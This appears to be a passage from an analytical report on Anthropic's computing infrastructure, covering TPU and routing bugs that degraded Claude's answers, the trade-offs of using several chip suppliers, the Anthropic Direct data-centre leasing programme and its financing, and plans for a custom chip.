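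- **Corrupted text.** On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPU servers. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or made obvious mistakes in code.
- **A compiler error.** In late August, a change to the code that picks the next token exposed a hidden bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs. Two parts of the calculation used different precision and disagreed about which token was most likely, so the program sometimes discarded the best one.

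The routing bug sent at least one message to the wrong kind of server for about 30 percent of the people using Claude Code in that period. The bugs were hard to find because they affected different models and platforms at different rates and the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake.

Two of the three bugs existed only on TPUs. With a single kind of chip, Anthropic would have had fewer places to look, but a bug on that chip would have exposed every user. The routing bug had nothing to do with chip design and could happen to any company that keeps separate groups of servers. So the episode is evidence that running several platforms makes faults harder to find, but not that it makes them more common overall.

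The account is more than a year old, and Anthropic has since added AMD's chips. Using AI to write kernels makes adding them easier, but it also produces far more new code to check.

### Why not rely on one supplier?

Concentrating on Trainium would have advantages. Engineers could spend all their time tuning one set of kernels, and every improvement would apply to every server. Buying more of the chips would give Anthropic more influence over Annapurna's designs, and Amazon might give it a larger discount. Anthropic could also move any job to any server without converting the model first.

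Anthropic gives up part of each advantage, but probably less than it seems. Annapurna already takes requests seriously from a customer that spends at least $110 billion with Amazon. A large enough platform also justifies having its own specialists, since even a thousand engineers cost little compared with a gigawatt of capacity, which costs billions of dollars a year.

The most convincing reason for using several suppliers is that Amazon alone could not have met Anthropic's demand. Anthropic planned to add about 3.6 GW in 2026, and Amazon would have struggled to deliver much more than its first gigawatt that year. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past.

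Bargaining power is, for now, a weaker argument for using several kinds of chip. Liang (2026) argues in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* that Anthropic's ability to move work between chips limits what Nvidia can charge. That should be true when chips are plentiful. During a shortage, a customer that needs every chip it can get cannot credibly threaten to leave, and Anthropic paid SpaceX's high prices for Nvidia GPUs even though it could run Claude on two other kinds of chip. The best chip for the money also changes from year to year, so a buyer committed to a single line would sometimes be stuck with a worse one.

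Using several suppliers also protects Anthropic from trouble at any one of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI products that compete with Claude. According to Forlini, the prospectus warns investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's business from what it orders. If one of them did so, Anthropic could move some of its work elsewhere.

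Having four chip families protects Anthropic against a bad design, a broken contract or an outage at one cloud provider. But Penchan points out that TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would disrupt supplies of Trainium, TPUs and GPUs at the same time.

### Anthropic Direct

Most of Anthropic's suppliers so far have been cloud companies, and Epoch AI says its cloud partners own virtually all of its computing capacity. That is starting to change with Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases the chips itself while other companies find the land and power, then build and operate a dedicated data centre. The first of these data centres opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, which lists Fluidstack among the companies that develop and run them.

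With an ordinary cloud contract, Anthropic pays one company for the chips, building, electricity and staff. Under Anthropic Direct, it arranges these separately, so it can shop around for each and avoid paying a cloud company's margin on all of them. At AWS's average margin, that could save it a lot. But Anthropic also takes on risks that a cloud provider would normally carry. Some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases from Broadcom, and some make it pay for natural gas at whatever the price is at the time.

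The programme also lets Anthropic choose its chips later. The prospectus describes the strategy as securing data-centre capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". A building that takes two years to finish can then receive chips that were not yet on sale when Anthropic signed the lease. The Amazon contract is less flexible because it ties Anthropic to one company's hardware for ten years, though it allows for newer generations.

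Investors are already financing this on a large scale. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced that its asset management arm and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would set up a company called Theseus Infrastructure to build data centres and lease them to Anthropic, starting in the United States. Separately, according to Epoch AI, lenders led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion of debt to pay for more than 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic. Broadcom promised to support $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic defaults. The other $4.5 billion has no such support, which suggests that at least some of the lenders trust Anthropic to pay.

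Forlini puts the rent under Anthropic Direct's five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. That is about $25 billion a year, more than twice the average yearly minimum under the Amazon commitment. Anthropic told investors it expects the programme to become "a growing share" of its computing investments.

Amazon's share of Anthropic's spending is therefore likely to fall even if the amount rises. If payments are spread evenly, the Amazon minimum is about 16 percent of what Anthropic owes all its suppliers in the year to September 2027. From then until the end of 2030, it is about 9 percent of Anthropic's existing commitments, which average about $117 billion a year. But if Anthropic took all 5 GW, it would probably pay Amazon at least $31 billion a year at current costs, and Amazon's share would be a little over a fifth.

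If Anthropic installed Trainium in these data centres once Amazon starts selling it outside AWS, Trainium's share of Claude's computing could fall less than AWS's share of the spending. But the hardware in the $34.5 billion financing is Google's, and Anthropic would be comparing Trainium3 with chips two years newer.

Anthropic may eventually have its own alternative to Trainium. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported in August that the company had confirmed it was planning a chip, and ServerNews reports that it considered buying the chip developer MatX for $7 billion but dropped the idea. A new accelerator takes years to design and manufacture, so Anthropic's would probably compete with the generations after Trainium4, and the company has only an option on those.
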